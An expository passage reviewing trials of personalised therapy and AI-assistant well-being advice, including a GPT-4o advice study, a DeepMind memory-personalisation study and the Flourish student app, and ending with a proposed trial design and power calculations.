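Nye and colleagues argue that a small gain matters when a health service treats many people. They convert a gain of 0.14 into one additional good outcome for every 12.7 patients, and write that 127 patients in every 1,000 would do better. The correct number is 79 (1,000 divided by 12.7). That would still be a considerable benefit if personalising therapy cost little.

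The size of the gain depended on what the therapists personalised.

| What therapists fitted to the patient | Trials | Average advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, such as particular techniques | 4 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.74 |
| Intensity, such as a brief programme or full therapy | 3 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Type of therapy | 2 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.21 |

An assistant choosing between a walk and a gratitude journal for someone is doing something like choosing a type of therapy, where the evidence is weakest. However, both trials in that row matched patients to therapies by informal judgement. In trials that followed a rule, a guide or a statistical model, the average advantage was 0.26. Grove and Meehl would have expected formal methods to do better, but these trials can't confirm it, because the trials that used informal judgement were also the ones that chose between types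 of therapy. Only one of the 17 trials in the review used a full statistical model, so methods like the Personalized Advantage Index remain almost untested in new patients.

Expectations are a more serious problem, because patients usually knew whether their therapy was personalised, and they rated their own symptoms. Someone who hears that a programme was designed just for her may expect more from it and report feeling better. Some researchers avoided this by randomly assigning therapists to give either matched or unmatched treatment, without telling patients which they were getting. According to the protocol for *PERMEPSY*, a trial of group training for people with psychosis, patients in five countries receive ten one-hour sessions of either standard or personalised training, and neither they nor their assessors know which. A personalised assistant could also be tested this way, as long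 as it didn't keep mentioning what it knew about users.

A newer review, *Randomized evidence on AI-enabled personalized treatment planning* (Yildiz and Yildiz, 2026), found that treatment plans personalised with the help of AI reduced depression by 0.35 standard deviations across seven trials with 757 people, but had no clear effect on anxiety. Many of these trials tested a chatbot that adapted to the user, and effects tended to be larger when the comparison group received little or nothing. A chatbot can do better than nothing even if personalisation adds no benefit. Most of the trials also took place before 2024, when few chatbots used large language models.

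### Advice from a chatbot that has the user's details

In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a general-purpose assistant on a much larger group (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). They recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about that topic, and then talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024.

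The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight of these, people discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions varied in three ways:

- They either emphasised safety or included only minimal guidance on it.
- They asked either for specific, practical steps or for general advice.
- They either included the participant's details or left them out. The details were demographic facts, questionnaire scores and the answers about the chosen topic.

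The combinations of these make eight conditions. People in a ninth condition talked to the model about a hobby or interest instead. A separate model screened all the replies and blocked any it classed as harmful, which would otherwise have reached about 1% of participants.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Access to personal details raised the proportion from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems still said they had followed it. An assistant's advice therefore seems likely to affect what people do, which makes it more important to know whether the advice helps.

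Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep, anxiety and social life into one well-being score. The table shows the differences between groups at the follow-up.

| Comparison | Difference in well-being | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All personal advice, compared with hobbies | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalised advice, compared with unpersonalised | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
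| Personalised advice, compared with hobbies | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1. If these do, personal details improved later well-being by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, equivalent to 0.1 points on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2. But people who received personalised advice were no better off than people who had talked about gardening or board games, and immediately after the conversation they were slightly worse off, by 0.07. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details made up for some of the discomfort of discussing a problem but didn't otherwise improve people's lives.

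The extra advice-following can explain very little of the 0.05. People who followed their advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. Even if following the advice caused all of that difference, getting another 4.1% of people to follow it would raise average well-being by less than 0.005. The details may instead have made the advice better, or made people feel understood. The effect could also be due to chance, since its interval starts close to zero and the researchers examined several features of the instructions and several outcomes.

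It is also doubtful that following the advice caused the 0.11. Among people who had talked about hobbies, those who followed the model's suggestions improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better later, whatever the advice is. Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

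The hobby group makes the main result hard to interpret. The model gave these people suggestions too, and 59.5% said they had acted on them. Spending more time on a hobby, or doing it with other people, might well improve someone's life. So the personal advice could have been useless, or it could have helped about as much as the hobby advice did. By the follow-up, average well-being had roughly returned to its starting level in both groups, which suggests that neither conversation had much lasting effect. But the study had no untreated group to show how people would have fared without either conversation.

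The comparison between personalised and unpersonalised advice has a different weakness, because people in the unpersonalised conditions could still tell the model anything about themselves during the 20 minutes. A man who wrote that he had two small children and worked nights would have received advice for a father on night shifts even without a profile. The trial therefore tested only what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation, so taking a person's circumstances into account could have a larger total benefit.

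Other features of the trial limit what we can learn from it about today's assistants. In a single conversation, an assistant cannot find out whether its last suggestion worked. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may make better use of what they know. But better advice might still have little effect on well-being in three weeks, since few people change careers or repair a marriage that fast.

The researchers also checked for harm to some people that the averages would not show. In each condition, 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions. That is reassuring, but the advice could still have prevented worsening in some people and caused it in about as many others, like the drug in Mueller and Pearl's example that saves as many patients as it kills.

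### Five days of personalised conversations

Using an assistant every day might have effects that a single conversation does not. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to discuss their relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and analysed the 992 who completed the study. In one group, the model kept no information from earlier days. In the second, it received summaries of the previous conversations, which the researchers call memory-based personalisation. In the third, it had a description of the participant's personality, life events and hobbies, based on a long survey.

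People rated both personalised models as much more personalised than the third. But over time, all three groups came to see their model as more competent, more useful and closer to them, and personalisation did not significantly affect how fast this happened. It also made no clear difference to how appropriate people found the replies or how much they regretted what they had shared.

Personalisation did change some attitudes and behaviour. After the first conversation, people with either personalised model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a model to seem to know them already, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the memory-based model had nothing to remember on the first day. As the researchers note, its instructions on how to personalise also differed from the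 ordinary model's, and the wording may have put people off. By the fifth day, the gap in willingness had roughly halved for the survey-based model.

The two kinds of personalisation also had different effects. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster with the memory-based model, although they did not feel they were being more open. People in the memory-based and unpersonalised groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice after the study than before it. The survey-based group did not have this decline, and ended up more comfortable consulting human experts than the unpersonalised group. The study did not follow participants after the fifth day, so it is unknown whether the decline lasted. If it did, it could matter for well-being, since being sociable is one of the few strategies with good experimental support.

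The outcome closest to well-being was self-efficacy, or people's confidence that they can deal with problems. It resembles the sense of competence that the OECD includes in eudaimonia. Neither kind of personalisation changed it significantly. The results do not cover mood, life satisfaction or relationships, so the advice could have improved any of these without affecting the findings.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others that did measure emotional and social health. Giving the model access to previous conversations had no detectable effect on either, but people became more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool, and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. In both studies, personalisation had clearer effects on how people related to the AI than on their well-being.

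### A well-being app for students

A trial of the Flourish app has more encouraging results. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as taking a nature walk, listing three good things or paying someone a compliment. It adapts its suggestions to the user's mood, goals and behaviour, and sends a weekly report on patterns in their mood. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list for it.

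By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotions, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. A broad measure of flourishing held steady for students with the app but declined gradually for those without it, perhaps because exams were approaching. Luettgau and colleagues' trial had no untreated group, so it could have missed this kind of benefit. The app had no significant effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

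The evidence for some of these benefits is fairly weak. Six of the 12 main outcomes improved significantly, all with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None would pass the strictest correction for testing 12 outcomes. Still, six is far more than the one or so we would expect by chance if the outcomes were unrelated. Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and another researcher advises the company and holds shares in it. Independent colleagues collected the data, and the team registered the trial in advance.

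The design can't show whether personalisation contributed anything. Students with the app also received the exercises, regular reminders to think about their feelings, a friendly chatbot, badges, and the knowledge that they were in the group expected to improve. Students on the waiting list received none of these. In Tomczyk and Ewert's review, exercises delivered through phone apps or diaries raised positive mood by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which is close to Flourish's 0.33. A version of the app that suggested the same activities to every student in the same order might have done just as well.

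Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they need a more active comparison group to find out which parts of the app work. To test the effect of personalisation alone, they could give every student the full app but, for half of them, have the chatbot pick activities at random from the same list. They also checked whether the benefits differed with students' background or initial mental health, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. But with 486 students, the trial could have detected only large differences.

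### How much could personalising help?

The gains in these trials are small, but people may still respond differently to the same advice. Suppose an assistant can recommend a daily walk or regular lunches with a friend. Each raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that a person's response to one activity is unrelated to their response to the other.

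If the assistant recommends walking to everyone, users gain an average of 0.2 points. If it knew exactly how each user would respond and recommended the better activity, the average gain would rise to 0.43. When two values come independently from the same bell curve with standard deviation s, the larger is on average s ÷ √π, or about 0.56 × s, above the mean. Here s is 0.4, so choosing the better activity for each user adds about 0.23 points.

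In practice, the assistant can predict only part of the variation in effects. If it predicts a share q of the variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √q, and the extra gain is 0.23 × √q. The table applies these formulas to the kinds of information described in earlier sections, assuming the assistant predicts the effects of both activities equally well.

| What the assistant knows about each activity | Share of variation predicted | Extra gain from personalising |
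|---|---|---|
| One typical moderator | 1% | 0.02 points |
| One unusually good moderator | 19% | 0.10 points |
| The good moderator and an eight-week personal trial | 42% | 0.15 points |
| The user's exact response | 100% | 0.23 points |

An extra 0.10 points is 0.05 standard deviations, the same as the benefit of personal details in the British trial. The match is a coincidence, because the spread of 0.4 is invented, but it shows that a benefit of this size is possible even when people differ greatly. A disappointing trial therefore isn't enough to conclude that everyone should do the same thing.

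A longer list of activities would make personalising more valuable. With ten activities instead of two, each gain in the table would be about 2.7 times as large. But testing ten activities for eight weeks each would take a year and a half, and few users would finish.

### What a decisive trial would compare

To find out which kind of evidence improves advice, researchers would need at least four groups of people who want advice about their own well-being.

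1. One group gets no advice until the trial is over.
2. Another gets population advice, which means that the assistant recommends whatever has the best average effect, without asking about the user.
3. A further group gets profile-based advice, in which the assistant chooses from the same activities using facts such as the user's age, sleep, health and working hours.
4. In the last group, the assistant starts from the same profile but updates its advice on the user's own outcomes. It randomises which weeks include an activity, and combines the results with what is known about other people.

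Everyone, including those who get no advice, would answer the same short question each evening, because keeping a diary may itself affect how people feel. The three advised groups would use the same model and spend the same amount of time talking to it. None of the trials above makes all of these comparisons. Everyone in the British trial had a conversation, and nobody in Flourish got unpersonalised suggestions.

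Each comparison between neighbouring groups would test a different view. The table gives the number of people each comparison would need for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming the gains from the example and a standard deviation of 2 points for life satisfaction.

| Comparison | Expected difference | People needed in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Population advice and no advice | 0.20 points | 3,100 |
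| Profile-based and population advice | 0.10 points | 12,600 |
| Updated and profile-based advice | 0.05 points | 50,000 |

These numbers hold only if everyone follows the advice. If only three-quarters did, as people reported in the British trial, each difference would shrink by a quarter and the trial would need nearly 80% more people. Adjusting for people's starting scores would roughly halve the number of people needed if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.7. Few universities could run a trial this large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, preferably with independent researchers analysing the data.

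The researchers would have to count everyone they assigned to updated advice, including those who stopped answering the evening questions. They would also need to follow people for much longer than two or three weeks. Yildiz and Yildiz recommend 6 to 12 months for trials of personalised treatment. Following people for that long would show whether a pattern found in someone's spring diary still holds in autumn.

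The participants' values matter too, so before random assignment each person could choose the outcome they care about most, such as sleep, patience with their children or a sense of purpose. The researchers could then compare the groups on progress towards these personal goals and on a common measure such as life satisfaction. The analysis would have to use each person's original choice, so that an assistant could not appear to succeed by talking them into an easier goal.

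A further group would help researchers separate the effect of good advice from the pleasure of feeling known. The assistant would tell these participants, like the others, that it had chosen an activity for them, but it would base the choice on a stranger's profile. If they did as well as people whose advice came from their own profiles, the facts in the profile would not explain the benefit. Participants would have to agree in advance that their advice might not be based on their own details, and the researchers would have to exclude any activity that could be unsafe for the person receiving it.
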